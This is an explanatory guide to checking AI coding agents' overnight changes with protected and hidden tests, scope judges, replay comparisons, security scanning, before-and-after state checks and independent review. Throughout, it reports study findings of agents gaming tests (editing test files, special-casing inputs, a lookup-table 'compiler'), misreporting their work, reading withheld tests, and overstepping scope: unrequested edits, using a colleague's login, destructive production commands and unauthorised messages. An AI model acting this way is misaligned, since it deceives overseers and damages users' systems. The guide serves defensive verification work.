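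| Author and dataset | Matched pairs | Unreviewed, code only | Unreviewed, code and pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Half of the agents' unreviewed combined changes merged within about 31 minutes. Pipeline changes got slightly more review in one dataset and less in the other, though the second result could be due to chance. Maintainers did not reliably give agents' pipeline changes the extra attention they need in either dataset.

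To check whether agents' pull requests were reviewed less often because project owners were merging their own agents' work, Soualhi and Suleiman looked separately at 2,232 pull requests from outside contributors who had no permission to change the repository. Of those written by people, 82.7% got a review, compared with 63.6% of those written by agents. After adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity, the odds of a review (the number reviewed divided by the number not reviewed) were 63.7% lower for agents. This figure covers all kinds of pull request, not just those that changed the pipeline.

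The data are also old. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' pull requests with no human review fell sharply after mid-2025. But an agent can still shape the tests it has to pass wherever CI uses the files in the change itself.

### Hidden checks

A hidden check is a test that the agent can't read or change, so the agent can't write a special case for it. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only instead restored the agents' performance and stopped them from editing tests, but didn't stop them from writing special cases. A team can get most of both benefits by giving the agent read-only tests to work with and running a separate hidden set at the end.

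The hidden tests should differ from the visible ones in more than the numbers they use. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used a random sample of each problem's existing tests as its hidden tests. Three solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 used shortcuts that didn't solve the problem in general, but they passed all the hidden tests because those tests resembled the visible ones.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used hidden tests that combine features. For a database, the visible tests might try joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The written specification already requires these combinations. On 30 large programming tasks, every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The worst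 gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the program's lines of code. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of the test inputs and their answers.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent pursued the score instead of the goal. That seems too strong, because an honest agent that builds each feature properly but connects them badly produces the same gap. The agent's intent hardly matters to the decision to merge, because software that fails when customers combine two features isn't ready.

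*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes an AI team at StrongDM that lets no person write or review code. Its agents took shortcuts such as `return true` to pass narrow tests. The team now often uses descriptions of what a user should be able to do, which are stored outside the codebase, and a model judges whether the software satisfies them. McCarthy gives no error rates, so the account shows that a company can run hidden checks but not how many faults they catch.

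Hidden checks also have to stay out of the agent's reach. Luo and colleagues blocked the route to a protected fix in one benchmark task and confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked. But a readable copy of the withheld test remained elsewhere in the agent's environment, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. Repeating the old exploit didn't reveal this leak, which appeared only when fresh agents attempted the task.

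### Protecting the tests during an overnight run

The shop's developer can set up the following before going home.

1. **Run the tests outside the agent's environment.** CI takes the finished commit and tests it on a fresh machine that the agent has never had access to. The agent's own test output can help explain a failure, but it doesn't count towards acceptance.
2. **Restore the protected files first.** Before the run, CI replaces the existing tests, their settings and its own instructions with the copies from the shared version. This should cover every existing test, because an agent can still gain a pass by weakening one that CI doesn't restore. CI runs the agent's new tests separately, so that a startup file among them can't affect the old ones. Instructions alone are not enough here. In Gomez's experiment, 15 of the 19 cheats that remained under the strongest measures were edits to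 test files.
3. **Keep some checks hidden.** One could export a refund for a gift card whose buyer has no address, a combination that the acceptance criteria already cover. The check belongs in a separate repository that the agent can't read. If it fails, the agent should learn which criterion it broke but not the exact input, and the team should replace any check whose details get out.
4. **Send changes to tests and pipelines to a separate approver.** If the task really does require a different test result, the restored test will fail, and someone other than the author has to decide which version is right. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend named owners for pipeline files, at least one human approval from someone other than the author, and no automatic merging. The approver should read these edits before the rest of the diff, because they determine what the green marks mean.
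5. **Ask the agent for a final report.** The instructions should forbid special-casing from the start. At the end, the agent should answer direct questions: "Did you change or work around any test? Does any code exist only to make a test pass?" A yes sends the change back or to the approver. A no doesn't replace any of the other checks, since agents sometimes misreport their work, but asking costs almost nothing and may bring out a special case that the agent would otherwise not have mentioned.

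## Finding side effects that passing tests miss

Even when the agent can't tamper with a test run, the tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and people rarely think to test for side effects. Other checks can find them, but each covers a different place, so it helps to sort side effects by where they appear.

| Where it shows | Examples | Checks that find it |
|---|---|---|
| In the diff | Rewritten code that had nothing to do with the task, a disabled test, a new outside package | A list of allowed files, a comparison of package lists, a judge that compares each edit with the task |
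| In behaviour the tests don't cover | A slower page, a security hole, a fault in another part of the product that uses the same function | Old and new versions run on the same inputs, timings, security tests, security scanning |
| Outside the repository | Deleted database rows, a rented server left running, an email to a customer, a new account with an outside service | A comparison of those systems before and after, a log of the agent's actions |

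An unrequested edit is visible in the diff, though reviewers can easily miss it if the diff is long. A slower page is harder to spot because the diff contains only the code that causes the slowdown.

### Comparing the diff with the request

Agents often edit code that people solving the same problem left alone. Goel and colleagues compared 14,591 blocks of agent-written code with the developers' own fixes and found that 18% of the blocks were outside every function the developers had changed. Some of these were probably reasonable alternatives, since a fault can often be fixed in more than one place.

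Agents also make changes when nobody has asked for any. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one short and had a model play the user for up to three more exchanges. In one version, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 treated these questions as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest of the three models tested. But serious overreach was uncommon. Across all versions, a model acting as judge gave about seven in ten continuations the lowest score for overreach.

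A clear statement of scope can prevent some unrequested actions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 500 harmless tasks and about 7,500 runs. When the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. But a written rule does not stop every model. When Lim and Neo changed the project's instructions to explicitly ban getting round file protections, two of their models stopped doing it completely, but Kimi K3 continued.

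The simplest check compares the changed files with the list in the acceptance criteria:

1. CI lists every file that differs between the agent's branch and the shared version. Deleted files count, and a renamed file counts under both names.
2. CI reads the list of allowed files from a place the agent can't edit, and fails the change if any file is missing from the list.
3. CI compares the old and new package lists. This includes the lock file, which records the exact version of every package, because one new package can bring in dozens of others.
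4. If the team wants a size limit, CI also counts files and lines. FrontierCode, by Lu and colleagues, can also cap the net growth in lines.

This check takes very little compute and always gives the same result for the same changes. But it can't detect an unrequested edit inside an allowed file, and it rejects necessary edits to any other file. A person or a model has to judge whether an edit serves the task.

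### Spotify's verifiers and judge

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, from December 2025, describes a system that combines ordinary verifiers with a model acting as judge. The company uses agents to make similar changes across thousands of software components. Its engineers worry most about pull requests that pass CI but do the wrong thing, because these faults are hard to spot among so many changes.

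The verifiers format, build and test the code. Each one switches on automatically when the project contains a certain kind of file. For example, `pom.xml`, a file used by the Java build tool Maven, activates the Maven verifier. The agent has a single "verify" tool, which doesn't show it which verifiers run. The tool returns either a short success message or the most relevant lines of the error, so long test logs don't fill up the limited amount of text the model can take in. The agent can use the tool at any time. The system also runs every relevant verifier again before it opens a pull request, and doesn't open one if any verifier fails.

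Spotify's judge is a language model that runs after all the other verifiers have finished and receives only the diff and the original prompt. Spotify added it because some agents went beyond their instructions, for instance by tidying unrelated code or disabling flaky tests (tests that sometimes fail even when the code is correct).

Over thousands of sessions, the judge rejected about a quarter of the changes, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent then corrected itself about half the time, so roughly one session in eight ended with the change still rejected. All these changes had already passed the other verifiers, which shows that a scope check can find many objections that tests miss.

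However, Spotify had not yet measured how often the judge was right. Some of the judge's rejections may have been wrong, and nobody counted the unrequested edits it let through. The figures also come from 2025 models, so current agents may do better or worse.

A team can get a more useful answer by having the judge review the diff one edit at a time. For each block of changed lines, the judge names the task sentence or acceptance criterion that the edit serves. It can mark each edit as required, as support for a required edit (such as a test), or as unrelated. The agent then removes the unrelated edits or explains why the task needs them.

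Goel and colleagues tried a version of this in which each model reviewed its own patch and removed every block it couldn't justify. They compared it with a mechanical method that removes a block whenever the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still pass without it.

| | Model audits its own patch | Remove blocks the tests don't need |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unneeded blocks found | 35.5% | 67.3% |
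| Share of removed blocks that were unneeded | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Patches that still solved the task | 98.2% | 89.1% |

The two columns cover different sets of patches because many patches had no suitable tests to run, but they still show a clear trade-off. The self-audit missed most of the unneeded code. The mechanical method found more of it, but over half of what it removed was code the patch needed, and about one patch in nine stopped working. Its results are therefore better used to show a reviewer which code to question than to decide what to delete. The experiment didn't include an independent judge, which might find more than the model that wrote the code.

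The scope check also has to run again after each round of review, because reviewers can cause unrequested edits. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes an example using a task from the astronomy library Astropy. An agent working alone solved the task with a 24-line patch. In a second attempt, the agent got a question from a reviewing model about what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The agent added a method for that case and also removed an existing setting. The resulting 32-line patch failed the hidden tests.

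### Running the old and new versions on the same inputs

The acceptance criteria for both exports compare new files with old ones. A team can extend this comparison to the rest of the product, including behaviour that nobody ever wrote down or tested. Unlike a property-based test, this comparison doesn't need a rule for the correct result, because the old version provides one. It works like this:

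1. The team records real inputs, such as a day's requests to the product, and replaces customers' private details with invented ones.
2. CI starts the old and new versions side by side, each with its own identical copy of the database. Stand-ins take the place of outside services and log what they receive, so that no customer gets an email or a charge from the comparison.
3. CI sends both versions the same requests in the same order. It saves every response, error, database change and outgoing message, along with the time each request took.
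4. A program lists the differences. A person or a model then sorts them into changes the task asked for, harmless differences and side effects.
5. Any difference that nobody can explain blocks the merge.

The method is especially useful when a change touches shared code. Suppose the shop's agent fixes the gift-card crash in a function that prepares addresses, and the packing slips use the same function. The export's tests don't print packing slips, but a day of recorded requests probably includes some. It also helps to search for every place that calls the function and check that the recorded inputs reach all of them.

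A request may take longer just because the machine is busy, so CI should time both versions over several runs on the same machine. It can also count database queries, since a page that used to need 3 and now needs 300 has a problem even if it loads quickly on a small test database.

Recorded inputs cover only what customers did that day. A model can write more inputs that target the change. Goel and colleagues used this method to find out whether unneeded code was harmless. They showed a model the task and one block of code, but not the tests. The model wrote several calls to the changed code, and the researchers ran them with and without the block. The results often differed because the block raised or hid an error on inputs close to the normal ones. Ordinary traffic might not include such inputs for months.

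The comparison doesn't show which version is right. If the old export leaves out refunds and the new one does too, the comparison shows no difference. New features have no earlier version to compare with, but the method can still show whether the rest of the product has stayed the same.

### Keeping harmless differences under control

The first comparison may produce so many differences that nobody reads them. Suppose the shop replays 2,000 requests and every response differs, because each one contains the time. Several steps make the list manageable:

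- **Run the old version against itself.** Anything that differs between two runs of the same code, such as a random order number, can't come from the agent's change. A program can find these fields and ignore them in the real comparison.
- **Remove the cause where possible.** Both versions can use the same fixed clock and the same starting point for random numbers, so that fewer fields need ignoring.
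- **Put lists in a standard order.** This is safe only if the order doesn't matter to whoever uses the result.
- **Group what is left.** Hundreds of differences often have one cause, and a person can explain the whole group at once.

After these steps, the shop might have 312 differences in three groups. In 300 of them, an export has gained gift-card rows, as the developer asked. Eleven error messages have slightly different wording. The last difference is the side effect. A packing slip now has an empty line where the customer's name should be, which would have been very hard to find among the original 2,000 differences.

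A side effect can go unnoticed in anything a rule says to ignore, so each rule should cover one field, such as the time of the export, and not the whole heading that contains it. The rules should be kept with the protected tests, where the agent can't change them.

### Security holes in code that passes its tests

Ordinary customers don't attack the product, so neither their recorded requests nor the usual tests are likely to expose a security hole. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, measured how often agents write code that works but isn't secure. They built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks, from security holes that open-source projects had already fixed:

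1. They found a past commit that repaired a hole in some feature, together with the tests its authors had added.
2. They went back to the version before the repair and removed the feature.
3. They asked an agent to build the feature from a description of what it should do. The description gave no details of the security risk.
4. They ran one set of tests to see whether the feature worked and another to see whether the hole was there.

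The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced a working solution in 57% of tasks, but 79.3% of those solutions had a security vulnerability. Only 11.8% of tasks ended with a solution that was both working and secure.

One task involved the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used system for building websites. When an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a fake check so that the reply takes about as long as any other. The agent's version returned immediately. It gave the correct answer, but an attacker who timed the replies could work out which usernames existed.

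Newer models do better. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes, and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) adds results from September 2026. Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it benefits from alarming results.

| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions | Source |
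|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% | Endor Labs |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% | Endor Labs |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% | Endor Labs |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% | Haynes |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% | Haynes |

In the benchmark, 57% of Fable 5.1's working patches still had the security hole. Haynes concludes that passing tests is no evidence of security and compares merging on that basis to flipping a coin. That holds for the benchmark, but the rate should be much lower for ordinary changes, because every benchmark task comes from a place where a person once left a hole. The scores may also overstate how well the models would do on a company's private code, since Endor Labs found that agents sometimes remembered the published repair from training.

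An example from the compiler for Vyper, a programming language, shows how functional tests miss such faults. When a program copies a list, the compiler has to copy the contents before recording the new length. Haynes reports that if those two lines are swapped, every functional test still passes, but a program can write to memory outside the list.

Warning the agent about security helped only a little in the original study. When Zhao, Wang and colleagues told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to identify the risks itself, that share rose to 14.5%, but the share that worked fell from 57% to 50%. *SecureVibe* (2026) compared secure and insecure solutions that both worked. The agents that wrote the insecure ones were less than half as likely to have planned and tested effectively for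 hidden risks. Training a model to do both raised its security score on SusVibes by 11.5 points. For an overnight task, requiring specific security tests therefore seems more promising than adding a general reminder to write secure code.

### What a security scanner can find

A security scanner reads code without running it and looks for known dangerous patterns. For instance, it can trace the text a visitor types into a search box and warn if that text reaches a database command without being cleaned, since an attacker could then type commands of their own. Other scanners look for passwords left in the code, or compare the package list with a database of known weaknesses. A team should scan both the old and the new revision and block the change only for new warnings, because hundreds of old warnings can hide a new one that matters.

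Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models, with GPT-5.5 the best of the latest group at 68%. Veracode produced these figures with a scanner it sells. According to its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update*, each model completes single functions that can be written securely or insecurely, and the scanner checks for four types of weakness. A pass means only that the scanner didn't find the weakness it was looking for. These rates aren't comparable with the SusVibes scores, which come from running tests on changes to whole projects.

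Scanners work best on faults that look alike in every program. A general scanner lacks rules specific to one program, such as that an invoice belongs to one customer or that two lines in a compiler must stay in a certain order. A team can add these rules itself. *Agentic Code Quality* (Osmani, 2026) recommends giving each check a distinct responsibility instead of relying on unit tests alone, and mentions architectural rules that a linter can enforce. For billing software, one such rule might require every search of the invoice table to include a customer number.

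### Comparing outside systems before and after

Some of the worst side effects don't change the code. In 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit ran destructive commands during a code freeze and lost production data, according to an incident report cited in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that an agent it was testing had acted against a real outside software project. Lim and Neo tested a more everyday case, in which an agent's login failed while it was submitting code and a colleague's login details were in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's login details in 1% to 6% of runs.

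The standard way to catch side effects is to compare the state of each system before and after the agent's work. AppWorld, one of two benchmarks that introduced this way of scoring agents in 2024, has agents write code to operate simulated apps. According to *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), AppWorld's tests accept different ways of doing a task but still detect unwanted changes.

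*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. An agent succeeds only if its replies contain the required information and the final database is identical to the one correct outcome. In one task, the customer should end up returning only a water bottle. If the agent also cancels another order, the final database differs from the correct one and the attempt fails. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded in fewer than half of the tasks.

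This check is simple because the researchers wrote every task to have only one possible outcome, while most real work allows several. Comparing final states also can't show whether the agent followed the right steps. The shop's policy requires the agent to ask the customer to confirm the return, but Yao, Shinn and colleagues point out that an agent could process it without asking and still pass.

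Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, developed a version that suits ordinary work better. Their agents use copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. The system saves every database table before and after the task and works out three lists:

- **Added:** rows that exist only afterwards.
- **Deleted:** rows that existed only before.
- **Changed:** rows with the same identifying number but different contents.

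Each task comes with a description of the changes it should produce and a short list of fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Every difference must match an expected change or affect only an ignored field. Otherwise the task fails, even if the agent did everything else correctly. A team can apply the same rule to an agent's test database, with expected changes as loose as "up to 20 new test orders".

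### Why checking the goal alone is not enough

A weaker form of state check confirms only that the requested result exists, such as a reply to a customer, and ignores everything else. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures what this misses. It tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the actions the user had authorised, plus a small allowance for harmless bookkeeping. A program then compared the log of the agent's successful actions with that list.

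In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent changed or sent something without authorisation. About half of these runs had effects that people outside the organisation could see. In a typical case, the user asked for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also added a comment to the internal ticket.

Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised action. But this figure includes deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding "Alice's email" when there were two. The agent was supposed to ask first on these tasks, so any action broke the rules, and there was no goal it could fail to meet. On the unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%, which is a fairer estimate for an agent with clear instructions, though it comes from models that companies have since replaced.

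Unrequested changes can also be rarer. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports on tasks that only asked agents to look something up. An agent using a command line made a change in 9 of 465 tasks, and one using ready-made tools did so in 2 of 466. These counts are based on the agents' requests and the replies, not on a comparison of the systems before and after, so they could miss changes that a request set off indirectly.

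More recent benchmarks use stricter state checks on longer tasks. Li and colleagues tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and failed any attempt with a wrong, missing or extra effect. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 66.5% of attempts, and the estimated chance of passing all 20 attempts at a task averaged 47.5%. Most failures came from errors that the agent didn't recover from, so these scores don't measure side effects alone.

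State checks also guard against false reports of success, which give the user no reason to check the result. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes the most dangerous fault as one where the user receives a clear report of success while the database contains something different.

### Checking outside systems after an overnight run

A log and a before-and-after comparison find different things. A log can show an account that the agent created, used and deleted again, which leaves nothing behind to compare. A comparison can show what a request set off without the agent's knowledge, such as a database rule that deletes a customer's orders along with the customer. A team should therefore use both:

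1. Before the run, a program lists everything the agent could affect. This includes database rows, running servers, user accounts, permissions and sent messages.
2. During the run, the agent works under its own account and reaches the network through a program that logs every request.
3. Once the agent and any jobs it started have finished, the program makes the same lists again, using a login that the agent doesn't have.
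4. The program matches each difference with the expected changes. It sends the rest to a person, along with the log entries from that time.

If other people are using the system, their changes will appear in the comparison too. The easiest solution is to give the agent a private copy. If that isn't possible, the separate account at least shows which changes the agent made.

Comparing the lists can't undo a sent email or reveal changes in an outside company's systems, so the team has to limit what the agent can access. Spotify's agent can read the relevant code, edit files and run the verifiers, while other software pushes the code and sends messages. With so little access, the agent can't do much outside the repository, so there are fewer side effects to look for.

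### An invoice patch that mixes up customers

The slow invoice export shows how a serious fault can get past most of these checks. The export writes its file 50 rows at a time. For each batch, it calls a shared function that fetches all of the customer's invoices for the month, so a large account repeats the same search hundreds of times. The agent's patch makes the shared function keep each result for 30 seconds and reuse it. Programmers call such a store a cache, and the label on each result is its key. The agent used the month as the key and left out the customer:

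1. At 9:00:00, customer A exports October's invoices. The cache is empty, so the function searches the database and stores A's invoices under "October 2026".
2. At 9:00:12, customer B exports October's invoices. The function finds a result under "October 2026" and returns it.
3. Customer B downloads a file of customer A's invoices.

The acceptance criteria required runs with two customers, but suppose nobody had written those tests before the agent started. Every existing test restarts the program and exports one customer's invoices, so the cache never holds another customer's data and all the tests pass. Exporting the large test account now takes 11 seconds. Even the test for recent payments passes, because it marks an invoice as paid a minute before the export and the cache lasts only 30 seconds.

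| Check | What it reports | Would it stop the fault alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | All tests pass | No |
| Allowed files | One changed file is outside the export folder | Yes, unless someone allows the edit |
| Package list | No new packages | No |
| Judge comparing edits with the task | Every edit helps to make the export faster | No |
| Old against new, one customer at a time | Only the time of the export differs | No |
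| Old against new, a day of mixed traffic | 41 of 6,000 responses contain another customer's invoices | Yes |
| Database before and after | No changes, because the export only reads | No |
| General security scanner | No new warnings | No |

The file check stops the patch, but for a reason unrelated to the leak. The developer would see that the shared function does cause the slowness and might reasonably allow the edit. The judge's answer would support that decision. That answer is correct, because the judge was asked about scope and the task needs the edit that contains the fault.

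To find the leak, the comparison with mixed traffic has to send requests at their original times, because the fault appears only when two customers ask for the same month within 30 seconds. If CI sends the requests more slowly, or restarts the program between customers, the difference disappears. The comparison could also miss wrong files if the team set it to ignore customer names and invoice numbers because the test data generates new ones each time. Some of the wrong files would then look right.

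Of the 41 wrong responses, 29 come from the page where customers view their invoices online. That page uses the same shared function, so the patch broke it too. The task description doesn't include the page, and the export's tests don't open it.

Including the customer number in the key fixes the bug. The team should also add a test in which two customers export the same month a few seconds apart, and confirm that it fails on the faulty patch. A linter rule that requires a customer number in every cache key for customer data would catch the same mistake elsewhere in the product.

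## Reviewing the diff independently of its author

In the invoice example, the judge only had to decide whether each edit served the task. A reviewer has to decide whether the change is correct and what else it does, and that judgment is more useful if it is independent. If the agent that wrote the cache also reviews it in the same session, it will probably overlook the missing customer number again, because it has already assumed that the month is enough to identify a set of invoices.

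### The parts of independence

A review can be independent of the author in some ways and not in others.

| Part | How to get it | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| A different author | Someone who didn't write the change reviews it | Defending one's own work |
| A fresh context | The reviewer starts without the author's transcript or summary | Following the author's reasoning into the same mistake |
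| A different model | Another company's model does the review | Gaps and habits that come from training |
| Separate evidence | The reviewer runs the code and consults sources the author didn't use | A wrong fact that both would otherwise rely on |
| No stake | The reviewer gains nothing if the change goes in | Pressure to approve |

IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, specifies three kinds of independence. Technical independence means that people who didn't develop the system check it. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to check and how, and financial independence means that the developers don't control the budget for checking. The last two are meant to remove any stake the checkers have in the outcome. None of the three addresses the case where the reviewer runs on the same model as the author.

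An AI reviewer can lose its independence if the developers who want their changes merged also write its instructions, because they may remove whatever leads it to flag those changes. Someone else should own the instructions and keep them with the protected files that an agent's change can't alter.

Reviewing in a fresh context may add little on its own. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code modules and tutorials, with five errors planted in each. Moving the review from the original session to a new one raised the F1 score only from 27.1% to 28.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The test may understate the benefit, because the planted errors didn't come from the author's own reasoning, so the original session contained no argument for them that the author could repeat. Starting a new session takes almost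 no extra effort, so it is still worth doing.

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which giving a second check separate evidence made a much larger difference than giving it a different model. Agents proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing a database's structure, often based on outdated information. An action went ahead only if two checks approved it. The second check used either the same small model as the first or a different one, and read either the same source or an independent one.

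| Unsafe proposals approved | Same source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source helped more than three times as much as changing the model. Part of the gain came from the reviewer being stricter. The first model, working alone, wrongly rejected 12.1% of safe proposals when it read the shared source and 26.5% when it read the independent one. A further test on financial documents didn't reproduce the effect, so these figures may not carry over to code review.

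Different models can still make the same mistake. Suppose the shop's patch includes a comment that orders without an address are test data. Two models that rely on the comment will both approve the patch, but a reviewer who looks up last month's orders will see that customers paid for the ones without an address.

### A procedure for the review

1. **Hand over the material.** The reviewer gets the task, the acceptance criteria, the diff and the whole repository at the exact revision, with a disposable environment for running it.
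2. **Hold back the author's account.** This includes the pull request description, the commit messages and the session transcript. Comments in the code have to stay, so the instructions should tell the reviewer to treat them as claims to check.
3. **Start from the criteria.** Before reading the diff, the reviewer lists what a correct change must do and which existing behaviour it could disturb.
4. **Trace the change outwards.** The reviewer finds every place that calls a changed function, and follows the data from where it comes from to where it ends up.
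5. **Run the code and try to break it.** Good things to try are empty values, repeated requests, two users at once and anything the tests leave out.
6. **Read the author's account.** A claim that the code doesn't support is itself a finding, while a good explanation may settle an open question.
7. **Review every new revision.** Each round should start in a new session, because a fix can bring in a new fault. Song cites an earlier experiment in which a second round by the same reviewer raised false findings by 62% and found no more errors.

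For the invoice patch, the fourth step leads the reviewer to the online invoice page. In the fifth step, the reviewer exposes the leak by exporting the same month for two customers in quick succession.

The author's account of a change can mislead a reviewer who reads it first. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. In one from the website-testing tool Selenium, a code comment and the pull request description both described what a condition was supposed to do. The code did something else, but every model accepted it.

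Agents can influence each other in the same way. In *POIROT* (2026), groups of agents voted on which part of a system had caused a failure. When the agents read each other's self-assessments before voting, unanimous votes became more common in all nine comparisons, and accuracy fell by as much as 49 percentage points.

AI reviewers also tend not to run the code. In the study by Yang, He and colleagues, the reviewers used 75% of their steps for reading and searching and only 8% for running anything. Running the code sometimes revealed bugs that reading had missed. On one task, Claude Opus 5 installed the development tools and built part of the project, which proved that a required file was missing from the finished program.

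### Checking the change against something outside the diff

A reviewer who has only the diff can check whether the code is consistent, but not whether it does what the developer wanted. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes this as checking the code against itself. The shop's faulty patch would pass such a review, because code that skips orders without an address can be tidy and do what its comments describe. The reviewer would find the fault only by comparing the patch with the criterion that every order must be in the export.

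A guide by Anthropic recommends three separate passes over each change, for bugs, for security and for agreement with the specification and plan. In its example, a change at an insurance company adds a panel that shows customers the status of their claims and requests fresh data every time the page redraws. Nothing in the diff suggests a problem, but the project's written plan requires the panel to store the data because the older system behind it accepts only 50 requests a second. The pass that compares the change with the specification and plan finds this fault.

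Reviewers often need outside evidence, which can also come from a function's callers, a library's documentation or the result of running the code. Yang, He and colleagues found that fewer than half of the bugs in their open-source tasks were visible in the diff alone. In two large company repositories, the share was 22.8%, and the AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5%.

### How a reviewer proves a finding

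A useful finding includes the input, what the code does with it, which criterion that breaks and where the fault is. A comment like "This may fail when several customers use it" gives a developer little to act on. If possible, the finding also includes a test that fails on the submitted revision and a fix that makes the test pass, so that CI can run the test with and without the fix.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gives the example of a function that should find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Claude Haiku traced the call with 35 and 21 and showed that it led to a call with 14 and 21, which then repeated forever. Haiku's fix swapped the arguments, and the repaired function returned 7.

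Farrag had six models review short programs. When a model correctly rejected a faulty program, its fix passed the program's tests 93.1% of the time, and model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted fault.

But asking the models for an explanation and a fix also raised the share of correct programs they rejected from 3.7% to 5.9%. Some of their proposed fixes broke programs that had been correct. An automatic filter that tested the fixes overturned only 62 of 195 wrong rejections, so testing the fixes leaves most false alarms in place.

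Some findings can't come with a failing test. If the diff adds an address function that duplicates an existing one, for example, the reviewer can only point to the original. Such findings should go to a person who knows the project.

### What AI reviewers find and miss

An AI reviewer can miss a fault or object to sound code. A benchmark should measure both errors, but few do so on real changes. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses 174 pull requests with one known fault each and counts how many of a reviewer's comments are useful. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its own review tool with Claude Code and counts how many comments match a known issue. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 265 changes to software such as Firefox and OpenSSL, nearly all of which introduced a security flaw. The table also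 includes RTLReview-Bench, a test on chip designs that Farrag summarises.

| Study | Material | Known faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrag | Short programs | About 99% | 3.7% to 5.9% of correct programs rejected |
| RTLReview-Bench | Chip designs | At least 96.5%, for 11 of 12 models | 2% to 59% of correct designs rejected |
| *OpenCodeReview*, its own tool | Code changes | 12% to 20% | 62% to 75% of comments matched no known issue |
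| *OpenCodeReview*, Claude Code | Code changes | 13% to 29% | 84% to 93% of comments matched no known issue |
| Pereira and colleagues, best systems | Pull requests | About 33% | Varied by system |
| Yang, He and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Pull requests | 71.9% | Not measured |
| Yang, Yang and colleagues, eight models | Security flaws | 32.5% to 78.1% | Not measured |

The near-perfect results come from small programs that came with complete specifications. A real change may contain hundreds of lines, and a fault in it may depend on code outside the change. Model age explains some of the other differences, since the best systems tested by Pereira and colleagues used models from the GPT-5 generation. Among the security reviewers, GPT-6 Sol found 76.2% of the flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol found 55.8%.

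A comment that matches no known issue may still describe a real fault that nobody recorded. This problem also affects *PROBE* (2026), in which Claude Opus 5 searched five whole repositories. It found 21.2% of the known bugs, and 10.0% of its findings matched a known bug, so someone still has to read the other 90%.

The 71.9% figure for Claude Opus 5 covers bugs that human reviewers caught before the merge and an equal number that came to light later. Within its first five comments, Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second. The result for the second group is the stronger argument for adding an AI reviewer, because those bugs had already reached the shared code. However, the AI reviewer would still have missed about a fifth of the bugs that people caught. Both figures leave out bugs that nobody has found yet.

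When AI reviewers miss a bug, they have usually looked in the right file. In the study by Yang, He and colleagues, the reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In 68% of the misses in the security study, the reviewer also reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave a different cause. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a data-transfer program, left a request pointing at memory that the program would later release. All eight models commented on the file, but several mistook the problem for a memory leak or a logic error. A developer who disproves a reviewer's explanation should still check the surrounding code before dismissing the finding.

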